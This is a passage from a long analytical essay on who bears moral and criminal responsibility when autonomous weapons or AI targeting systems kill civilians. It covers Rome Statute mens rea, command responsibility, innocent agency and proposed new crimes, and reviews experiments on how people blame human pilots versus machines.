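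Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming that person protects the people who designed and bought the system. Filler similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can record who approved a strike, and the exact second they did so, without showing that they thought about it.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raises a more fundamental objection. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging and takes it to mean answering to other people. On this view, following the law is not enough, and the people a strike affects must count as human beings, not data points. An officer who followed the regulations but could tell a dead man's family only that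 he had been on a list would not have been responsible in her sense.

Like Sparrow's demand that relatives learn the reasons for a death, this standard rules out much ordinary shelling as well as the software. She might well accept that, but it would then be a mistake to assume that human approval worked until AI arrived.

Even if the person who approves a target is a convenient person to blame, he is not innocent, because he can refuse or ask for more time. Similarly, the mortgage employee did not design the foreclosure business, but he did not have to sign. The approver deserves blame for approving a strike without knowing whether the target is innocent. That is usually less serious than knowingly killing an innocent man, and the people who gave him 20 seconds may deserve more blame. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same hearing that if commanders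 decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people set. For Lavender, that would mean asking both who approved each name and who accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

A signature doesn't show how carefully an officer reviewed a target. Investigators would learn more from how often officers rejected targets and what happened to those who did. If officers almost never refused although one target in ten was wrong, their review caught few of the errors. If those who refused got into trouble, most of the blame belongs to their commanders.

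## War crimes law and the mental element

An officer who approves a strike without checking it may deserve blame without being guilty of a war crime. A court can convict the officer only if prosecutors prove the mental element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that helping to cause an unlawful attack is not enough to make a commander or programmer criminally responsible. This makes prosecution difficult when a weapon attacks something that nobody meant it to attack.

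The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can try individuals for the war crimes listed in Article 8 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. It has jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of its member states, which include Ukraine but not Iran, whatever the nationality of the accused.

### Intentionally directing an attack against civilians

Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. A prosecutor has to prove that:

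- the accused directed an attack;
- the object of the attack was civilians of this kind;
- the accused intended them to be its object;
- the attack was part of an international armed conflict, and the accused knew the facts that made it one.

Nobody has to die. A sniper who shoots at a farmer and misses has committed the crime.

The word "object" excludes side effects. If a commander fires at a radar, certain that the clinic beside it will collapse, she does not make the patients the object of her attack. A prosecutor would have to charge her under Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which covers launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law therefore distinguishes aims from side effects much as the doctrine of double effect does.

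Article 30 makes intent and knowledge the default mental element for crimes in the Statute. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it, or if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This is wider than the everyday meaning of intention because it includes some results that a person expects but does not want. In 2014, the ICC's judges read the quoted phrase narrowly in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. They required virtual certainty rather than awareness of a risk, so the accused must have known that the result would follow unless something unexpected prevented it.

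An older treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), has a different standard. Under Article 85(3), making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if it is done "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross's commentary, quoted in Ohlin's *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), "wilfully" includes recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It does not include ordinary negligence, where a person never thinks about the result. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. A commander who took a known risk might therefore be guilty before a court that applied the Protocol this way, but not before the ICC.

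The crime of attacking civilians does not fit a malfunctioning weapon very well under either treaty. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo thinks such errors are more likely to make an attack indiscriminate than to make it an attack on civilians. An indiscriminate attack strikes military targets and civilians without distinguishing between them, as when a gunner shells a whole town because it has a barracks somewhere in it. Neither treaty has a war crime that covers every indiscriminate attack.

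Judges have worked around this by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The Yugoslav tribunal did so in Galić's case, and the ICC in that of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander. Bo points out that the two wrongs usually involve different states of mind, since someone who attacks indiscriminately is mostly taking a risk with civilians' lives rather than aiming at them.

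### One launch at three probabilities

Suppose a commander wants an autonomous weapon to destroy only the tanks in a half-deserted town. She believes from its test results that there is some chance it will attack a civilian vehicle, but she launches it anyway. It destroys a bus and kills the passengers. Whether she is guilty depends on how large she believed that chance was and on which law the court applies.

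| | 1% | 30% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | No | No, but a court might not believe her |
| Knowledge | No | No | Disputed |
| Acceptance of the risk | Doubtful | Depends on her attitude | Yes |
| Recklessness | Only if the risk was pointless or easy to avoid | Yes, unless a great deal depended on the attack | Yes |
| Guilty under the Rome Statute? | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Guilty under Additional Protocol I, if "wilfully" includes recklessness? | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

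**Purpose** does not depend on how likely the harm is. If the commander would have been glad to see the weapon spare the bus, she did not aim at the passengers, even if the chance of hitting them was 95%. If she wanted them dead, she had that purpose even at 1%, as an assassin does when taking a very long shot. But judges usually have to infer what a person wanted from what she did, so a commander who launches at 95% will struggle to convince them that she wanted to hit only the tanks.

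**Knowledge.** Lawyers can disagree about whether a commander who expects a 95% chance of harming civilians is close enough to certain. The ICC's judges have not put a number on virtual certainty. A prosecutor could argue that a weapon that spares civilians one time in twenty does so only by luck, and the commander's lawyer could answer that she had a real hope of success.

They can also disagree about whether knowledge is enough for this crime. Bo (2022) wrote that the Statute covers a person who is practically certain that an attack will hit civilians. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes crimes of this type as requiring direct intent, and cites a 2008 ICC decision. On that stricter view, even a commander who was certain that the weapon would attack the bus would not be guilty if she did not want it to.

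**Acceptance of the risk.** Lawyers in Germany and many other countries recognise a state of mind between knowledge and carelessness, called *dolus eventualis*. A person has it if she sees that a result may happen and reconciles herself to it. At a 30% risk, the commander has it if she decided that some civilian deaths were acceptable, but not if she sincerely trusted that all would go well, perhaps because the weapon had made no mistakes the week before. It is hard to tell afterwards which attitude she had, and any defendant has good reason to say she was optimistic.

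According to Ohlin, some scholars think "intent" in Article 30 includes this state of mind because they were trained to regard it as a kind of intent. Lawyers from English-speaking countries tend to disagree. The ICC's judgment in Katanga supports their view, so the 30% commander would probably be acquitted in The Hague.

A person is reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk. Optimism is no defence, so a commander who launches despite a 30% risk is reckless unless the attack was extremely important. A 1% risk is harder to condemn, since ordinary bombing often carries risks of that size. But if she could have removed the risk by waiting an hour until the last bus had gone, launching might be reckless even at 1%.

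Small risks add up over many launches, as in the example of the thirty drones. But a criminal charge normally concerns a particular attack, and for that attack the commander believed the chance was 1%. This seems fair, because otherwise the head of a large ambulance service, who knows that one of her drivers will eventually kill a pedestrian, would count as intending the death.

The prosecutor's job would usually be harder than in this example, where the commander has a figure. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap*, argued that the ICC crime should be read to include risk-taking, since that would better capture what is wrong with knowingly accepting a risk to civilians. However, she concluded that most cases where people and machines select targets together would not meet even this lower standard, because the machine changes what the people notice and understand.

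A real commander may know only that the weapon passed its tests, which perhaps took place in a desert. An operator watching twenty weapons may never think about a bus. Neither consciously accepts the risk of attacking it, so they are negligent at most. The Lavender officers in Gaza were unusual because they reportedly knew the system had an error rate of 10%. If that report is accurate, they took a known risk with each name they approved, which might be enough under the Protocol but probably not under the Statute.

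### Whether the commander attacked the bus

The prosecutor also has to prove that the accused carried out the attack. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that the act belongs to the weapon's user even if a system failure leads the weapon to hit something the user did not intend. Her argument would rule out the defence that the commander sent the weapon to the town but the weapon attacked the bus. It also fits the ICRC's view that an attack begins when someone launches the weapon.

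Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, similarly holds that whoever decides to deploy an autonomous weapon is responsible for the attack, even though nobody controls the particular strike. He would also hold people responsible for programming a weapon to commit war crimes. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2023) quotes his further point that the programmers' commander is accountable too if she knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing.

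Schmitt is right that a human being has to answer for the attack. But in his clearest cases somebody programmed the weapon to commit a crime, which no one did in the case of the bus. A commander may have to answer for an attack without being guilty of intending to attack civilians. Marco Sassóli, another specialist, compares her to a commander who tells a pilot to bomb a military headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. He uses the comparison to show that it is fair to hold her responsible, but it also shows the limits of her responsibility, because a court would still have to ask what she believed was in the building.

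Someone else, such as an operator, may see the weapon turn towards the bus, have time to call it off, and do nothing. Bo notes that both treaties describe the crimes as actions, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack. But most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action if the person had a duty to act. The law of war arguably gives the operator such a duty, because those who carry out an attack must suspend it if they can expect it to be unlawful. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, states must also repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act.

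The Rome Statute is less clear. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. In any case, an operator is guilty only if she was actually able to stop the weapon, so it would be hard to convict an operator for failing to act when she had two seconds to do so.

Lawyers also disagree about whether programmers can commit war crimes. Gaeta thinks they generally cannot, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and programmers usually do their work in peacetime, before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. Bo, as Gaeta reports, thinks programmers keep some control over the weapon through its code even after the army has sent it out, so they could be responsible if they were able to foresee the crime. Gaeta's point is strongest for a company that sold a weapon years before the war, and much weaker for an engineer who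 updates the software every week during the war.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This route is attractive to prosecutors because the "should have known" standard requires only negligence. Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

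Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. If a soldier shoots prisoners, his commander may also be responsible for that crime. But when a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, there is no crime for the commander to be responsible for unless the weapon has a guilty mind. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that command responsibility therefore does not apply between a commander and a machine. The exceptions are Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who think an autonomous weapon can have the mental element that a crime requires.

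Formal tests of intention support these two less than they might seem to. Under such a test, a weapon rewarded for every building it hits can count as aiming at a clinic, but that weapon has no concept of civilians. If a weapon simply misclassified a bus as a tank, the test would find no unlawful aim.

A commander's duty to punish her subordinates also makes little sense if they are machines, as some critics of autonomous weapons have pointed out. Her duty to prevent crimes still makes sense, because she can ground a type of drone after one has attacked a bus, just as she can disarm a soldier who has threatened prisoners. Extending the law to cover such cases would be reasonable, but judges could hardly do so by pretending that the drone had committed a crime.

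Command responsibility still applies if a person uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, and prosecutors do not always need to identify that person. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslav tribunal held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the accused's control. Heller argues that this removes much of the difficulty that arises when many people are involved in one weapon. If it is clear that someone in a drone unit deliberately set the drones on civilians, the unit's commander may be responsible even if nobody identifies that person.

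### The machine as an instrument

A person can also commit a crime by using someone else. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace commits murder through her innocent son, which English-speaking lawyers call innocent agency. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute has a similar rule for someone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

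Ohlin argues that lawyers developed this idea for something very like an autonomous weapon. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, the court rejected his claim to have been a cog in a machine and saw him as the man who drove it. The German jurist Claus Roxin built a general theory on the case. Under this theory, a leader commits a crime through an organisation if it carries out his orders as a matter of course and can replace any member who refuses.

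Ohlin observes that an actual machine also meets these conditions. It meets them even if it chooses its own targets, because the leader of a criminal organisation likewise controls whether the crime happens while the members decide many of the details.

A person used as an instrument can also be guilty of the crime. In a German case of 1988, two people persuaded a credulous policeman that an evil "Cat King" would kill millions unless he sacrificed a certain woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. The court convicted him of attempted murder, and it convicted the two manipulators as perpetrators who had acted through him. Ohlin concludes that a commander can be guilty of a crime she commits through a weapon whether or not the weapon is a moral agent. If so, a court can try her without first settling whether machines can be moral agents.

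If the weapon is merely a thing, the commander commits the crime herself, as she would with a rifle. She would therefore gain little by objecting that Article 25 refers to another *person*, which a weapon is not.

A more serious problem is that Eichmann wanted the murders to happen. The rule about instruments makes the machine's act the commander's, but it does not make up for her lack of intent. If Grace had carelessly kept rat poison in an unmarked jar, and her son had mistaken it for sugar, his act would not make her a murderer. The commander whose weapon attacks a bus is more like Grace in this case than like Eichmann.

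The legal scholar Neha Jain, whose proposals Danaher reports, distinguishes two kinds of autonomous weapon. A weapon with strong autonomy acts on its own reasons and experience. If it is not fit to be held responsible, its commander can be guilty of its acts in the same way as Grace, provided the commander intended the act or knew the weapon would do it. If the weapon goes beyond its orders, Jain turns to command responsibility. That doctrine would solve the problem of the missing subordinate only if such a weapon could commit a crime.

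A weapon with emergent autonomy merely adapts to its surroundings, using unpredictable sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. No weapon that armies now use is more autonomous than this. The commander of such a weapon may be unable to foresee what it will do, so Danaher thinks convicting her as someone who acts through an instrument would require lowering the mental element to recklessness or negligence.

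Even then, the lawyers would have to agree on what recklessness means. Danaher asks whether the commander herself must have thought the risk substantial, or whether others may judge that. The difference matters because officers may be used to risks that would horrify most civilians. He also asks whether she must have foreseen harm to particular people or only harm of a general kind. Requiring only general foresight is surely better for autonomous weapons. A commander who lets a machine choose its targets cannot foresee which bus it will attack, and if the law required her to foresee harm to particular people, she could escape responsibility by never finding out who was in the town.

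If negligence were enough, a court would ask what a reasonable commander would have foreseen. Danaher worries that a reasonable commander always foresees some risk from an autonomous weapon, so almost any accident might count as negligent and armies would stop using them. But a reasonable commander may take a foreseeable risk after proper care. Surgery, for example, continues under negligence law even though surgeons foresee that some patients will die.

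Treating people as instruments may also help with one of Heller's examples. An officer launches a weapon without knowing that it confuses police uniforms with military ones, and it kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested the weapon knew about the fault. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. However, as Ohlin notes, aiding and abetting requires someone else to have committed the crime, and the officer has committed none. It would make more sense to say that the programmer acted through the unwitting officer. But the prosecutor would then have to prove that the programmer wanted the policemen dead or was nearly certain that the weapon would attack them, and knowing about the fault is not enough to establish either.

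### How large the gap is, and compared with what

War crimes law can deal with a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose. It is much harder to apply to one who knowingly risks killing them, and hardest to apply to one who never thought about the risk.

Heller, who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, argues that the same is true of ordinary soldiers. In his view, critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees accurately, thinks rationally and stays calm under fire. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they make mistakes for which no one goes to prison. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent. An officer who fires a missile at a depot with a few civilians nearby is not guilty either if dozens more arrive while the missile is in the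 air. Heller concludes that the lack of accountability is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they produce more of these unpunished errors than soldiers do.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats each unpunished error as proof that the weapons are unacceptable. Bo objects that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target, so there is little to compare the machines with. She adds that software mostly helps people choose targets, so many errors involve both the software and its users. She also does not accept that the present lack of accountability is inevitable, and quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The commander blames the intelligence, and the analyst blames pressure from the commander. That would be a reason to improve the law for soldiers and machines alike.

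Machine errors also spread differently from human ones. Gaeta cites a warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every identical one. One soldier might mistake an ambulance for a tank, but a thousand drones with the same software could all make that mistake on the same morning. Perhaps no commander would be guilty of those first attacks, but one who launched the drones again the next day could hardly plead ignorance. Heller himself makes this point about weapons that have already behaved unpredictably.

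### New crimes, objective standards and payment by the state

National criminal law usually has a lesser crime, such as manslaughter, for people who kill without meaning to. Ohlin points out that international law has no equivalent. A court that convicted the 30% commander of intentionally attacking civilians would put her in the same category as someone who hunted them down. If it acquitted her, it would seem to say that she had done nothing wrong. Ohlin therefore proposes a separate, less serious crime of recklessly committing a war crime. He admits that the ICC's member states are unlikely to make large changes to the Statute.

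Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, goes further and proposes a crime of negligent deployment of autonomous weapons. It would apply to people responsible for designing, deploying or controlling the weapons, and would cover a substantial risk of unlawful harm as well as actual harm. A commander who never asked what her weapon could misidentify as a tank could be liable. A junior operator might also go to prison for failing to see a danger that her superiors had hidden. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns against stretching criminal law beyond what is fair to the accused. Any such crime would therefore have to take account of what each person could have found out.

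The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Many legal rules depend on intent, which they think AI programs lack, so they would judge the programs by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. The people and companies behind the programs would be responsible. Their main examples are defamation and copyright infringement, not war.

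Under this approach, the weapon fell short if a careful soldier would have recognised the bus, whatever the software computed and whatever the commander believed. That would be a sensible basis for deciding whether an army may keep using the weapon or whether the passengers' families should receive compensation, but a poor one for sending the commander to prison. She might have tested the weapon thoroughly and chosen the safest hour of the night, in which case its failure would show only that she was unlucky.

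Rebecca Crootof, another American legal scholar, also opposes convicting people in such cases. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that no one can or should be criminally liable unless a human being acted wilfully. A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation instead of going to prison. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which caused many accidental injuries and so encouraged the growth of modern tort law. She proposes making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. Families could then receive compensation without proving that anyone had a guilty mind, and states would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons.

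States are already responsible for what their armed forces do. Gaeta calls it "unquestionable" that this includes the actions of autonomous weapons, even unintended actions. Otherwise, she argues, it would be almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the law when its weapons hit civilians. But an attack attributed to a state is unlawful only if the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions or by using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as separate frameworks. Saxon thinks they should complement each other.

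State responsibility can bring victims compensation even when no one is convicted, as an older case shows. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. No one stood trial, and no court ever decided who had been at fault. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. The families got this money only because the two governments reached an agreement, and many victims of war have no government able to obtain one.

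### Prosecutions so far

According to Bo, no one had been prosecuted by May 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. She therefore draws on accidents with aircraft and self-driving cars. In some of these, the pilot or driver became what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. Bo fears that courts might treat weapon operators the same way.

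In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants over the war in Gaza for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men were responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks intentionally directed against civilians, among other crimes. In its public announcement the Court referred to two such attacks and did not mention the Lavender targeting software. Israel, which is not a member, disputes the Court's jurisdiction.

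The Ukrainian investigation into the three deaths at the filling station in Zaporizhzhia could produce one of the first cases about a drone that chose its own target. A prosecutor might avoid much of the difficulty by focusing on the station rather than the deaths, because intentionally attacking a civilian object is also a war crime. If the launchers picked the station themselves, they plainly meant to attack it. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the station was civilian and that the launchers knew it, but not that they intended anyone to die. To prove intentional killing as well, the prosecutor would have to show what the launchers expected to happen to the people there.

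### A gap in the law and a gap in blame

The commander who launches at 30% would probably not be guilty under the Rome Statute, yet she is clearly to blame. She knew she might kill a busload of people and decided that destroying the tanks was worth the risk. The law has no suitable crime for her case, but legislators could create one.

Sparrow worried about a different responsibility gap, in which no one deserves blame. A new crime cannot close that gap. If the commander tested the weapon carefully, believed the risk was tiny and had good reason to attack, a court should acquit her of negligent deployment. Convicting her anyway would give the families someone to blame, but she would have done nothing wrong.

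Much of the legal writing on a "responsibility gap" concerns people who were at fault but whose fault does not match any crime, so it supports Sparrow less than it may seem to. For example, in the case of the school in Minab, the UN mission's finding about what the United States knew sounds like recklessness, which the ICC's judges have not treated as enough, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the Court. The children's deaths may well never lead to a trial in The Hague, but that would not show that no one was to blame.

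## Experiments on whom people blame

Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. He gave no evidence for this, but researchers have since tested the claim by giving people stories much like his.

### A general, a pilot and a machine

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's example. In their version, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

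The researchers recruited 398 people online. After dropping those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, they had 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Each participant rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whoever carried it out, but they held Woods more responsible than EMEX2. In Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft of the paper, the overall difference is 0.89 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. It was largest in Germany (1.22) and smallest in the United States (0.62). Even so, EMEX2's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Most participants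 would have answered 1 if they had found the idea of a responsible machine absurd.

However, an average can hide a split among participants. If 60% of them gave EMEX2 a 7 and the other 40% rejected the idea completely by giving it a 1, the average would still be 4.6.

Participants rated the general as more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods, by 0.65 standard deviations overall. The difference disappeared when the ratings for pilot and general were averaged, so replacing the pilot with a machine seems to have moved responsibility to the general without reducing the total.

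Participants put more of the blame on General Smith when EMEX2 did the bombing than when Woods, the human pilot, did. Kneer and Christen's claim that participants partly excused the humans who worked with a machine is therefore misleading about Smith. It is true only in the sense that participants held no human in the EMEX2 version, including Smith, as responsible for the bombing as they held Woods for his own.

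### Orders as an excuse

Woods could not say that he was only following orders, because the general had told him to bomb a factory. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) used a story from the film *Eye in the Sky* in which the decision-maker can obey or refuse. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on a compound. The strike would stop terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing, but it might kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

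In the first of their three studies, 720 people read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated the decision-maker's blame from 0 to 100. The researchers then excluded anyone whose written explanations rejected the idea that a machine could make moral decisions, for instance by saying it was merely programmed. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of those excluded had given the machine little or no blame. The results therefore describe people who accept that a machine can be a moral agent.

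Among those who remained, 26% thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. The pattern reversed for the machines, with 20% objecting to cancelling and 28% to launching. Blame ratings showed the same reversal, though the effect was small.

The researchers ran two more studies, with about 550 people each, to check whether people simply expect different things of pilots and machines. They asked what the decision-maker ought to do before revealing what it did. Support for launching was between 80% and 83% for the human, the drone and the AI. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a review of such research, also conclude that people apply the same norms to humans and machines in life-and-death decisions.

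Malle and colleagues think the commanders' approval explains the difference, because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command and a machine as more independent. The approval therefore helps to justify the pilot's decision if he launches and counts against him if he cancels. To test this, they told some participants that the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but for the authorised pilot the gap was only 8.5 points. The smaller gap fits their explanation, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

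So participants seem to treat superiors' approval as a partial excuse for the person who goes along with it. But most participants also thought launching was right, and they might not excuse a pilot who had obeyed an order to bomb surrendering soldiers. The researchers did not ask about the commanders, so it is unclear whether participants shifted blame from the pilot to them.

Later experiments on end-of-life care also suggest that the difference in how people judge humans and machines depends on the action. People approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's, but the difference disappeared when the doctor continued treatment or carried out active euthanasia.

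### What the machine knew and wanted

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked people about a machine's mental states, which neither of the military studies did. In their story, Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

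The 513 American participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis "knew" about the pollution and "wanted" it. Blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People blamed the robot somewhat less than the others, but rated its knowledge and desire about the same.

The result about knowledge shows less than it seems to, because participants had read in the story that "Jarvis knows this". Those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been reading carefully. The answers about desire are more informative, because the story did not mention what Jarvis wanted. Participants tended to deny that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, even when Jarvis knew it would happen. They therefore distinguished a foreseen side effect from an aim, for both the robot and the man. But nobody asked them whether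 Jarvis *intended* the pollution, and a person can intend something unwelcome, such as a painful visit to the dentist.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant "knew" literally. They showed participants four statements together: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in inverted commas), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not prefer the cautious wordings for the robot, and the researchers conclude that participants really did ascribe knowledge to it. This test is weak because participants could agree with all four statements, and apparently many did. It would have been better to make them choose one. In an earlier study by Jaime Banks, about 60% of people said no when asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind.

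Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. The researchers suggest that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human who can be held responsible. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

### Which judgements go together

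| What participants judged | Source | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | Kneer and Christen; Stuart and Kneer | No clear difference between human and machine |
| The agent's responsibility or blame | Kneer and Christen; Stuart and Kneer | Lower for the machine, but well above zero |
| Blame for launching or cancelling | Malle and colleagues | The pilot was blamed more for cancelling, and less for launching, than the machines |
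| Whether the agent knew or wanted the harm | Stuart and Kneer | Similar for human and machine |
| The commander's responsibility | Kneer and Christen | Higher when he sent a machine |

The clearest difference is between how people judge wrongness and how they judge blame. Participants thought EMEX2's bombing was as wrong as Woods's but held EMEX2 less responsible for it. In the farming study, the correlation between wrongness and blame was 0.70 across all 513 participants but only 0.52 among the 181 who read about the robot. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. An earlier study by John Voiklis and colleagues suggests why wrongness and blame can differ. People explained why an act was wrong by citing its consequences and the rules against it, but they explained blame by citing the agent's thoughts, intentions and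 choices.

Among participants who read about the robot, blame correlated with ratings of its knowledge (0.57) and desire (0.47), so people who attributed more knowledge or desire to the robot also tended to blame it more. This doesn't show that one judgement caused the other. The design partly explains the correlations, because telling participants that Jarvis knew raised all the ratings together.

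Calling a machine the cause of a death is also different from holding it morally responsible. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first, to encourage participants to keep the two separate, and the average ratings did differ. This makes it less likely that people who called EMEX2 morally responsible meant only that it had dropped the bomb. Some may still have meant only that, since people who are asked two questions in a row may feel they should give different answers.

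None of the three papers asked whether anyone should be punished. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used punishment to measure blame, and found that people in charge escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to another person. They say they do not know why participants punished as they did. In a 2021 paper, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states, and did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or satisfy a wish for retribution. If this is right, the wish to punish a machine does not depend on believing it has a guilty mind.

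### The retribution gap

In 2016, Danaher described the problem this might cause. He accepted that sometimes nobody deserves blame for harm done by a machine, but added that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. He used the term "retribution gap" for cases where this desire remains but no one is a fitting target. Danaher's gap differs from Sparrow's because it concerns what the public will demand, regardless of what people deserve.

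Danaher feared that people would find scapegoats, such as an operator who had done everything properly, and that a manufacturer might encourage them to blame the robot. If the wish to punish went unsatisfied often enough, people might lose faith in the law. He believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and he also worried that the gap would help those who want to abandon that idea. Kneer and Christen add that attitudes could adapt too far, so that people stop wanting to punish even commanders who are at fault.

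They regard their experiment as support for Danaher, because participants assigned as much total responsibility when the pilot was a machine. But they measured responsibility, not a desire to punish. They also concede in their 2023 draft that the evidence for an innate desire for retribution is mixed.

Another difficulty is that participants who blamed General Smith may have judged him correctly, if Simpson and Müller are right that it is negligent to send out a weapon unfit for the task. A retribution gap exists only if nobody deserves punishment, and a survey cannot establish that.

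Suppose that nobody deserves punishment, but the families of the dead soldiers still want someone to go to prison. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that such feelings cannot justify punishment. He compares them to implicit biases, which people should take responsibility for rather than act on. This seems right. The families' anger is a good reason to investigate and explain what happened, but it is not evidence against the general.

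### Whether commanders could shelter behind machines

The experiments differ on whether a commander can reduce her blame by sending a machine instead of a person. Participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent EMEX2 than when he sent Woods, but in the experiment by Feier and colleagues, delegating to a machine helped the person who delegated. Kneer and Christen call the two results consistent, but only by comparing the general with the human pilot. A commander choosing between a pilot and a machine would compare her own blame in the two cases, and on that comparison the results conflict. One reason may be that rating someone's responsibility is different from imposing a penalty.

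In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart found that the more sophisticated an AI system seemed, the more people credited it with mental states and blamed it. An army that tells the public its drones think for themselves may therefore draw some of the blame away from its officers, whether or not it means to.

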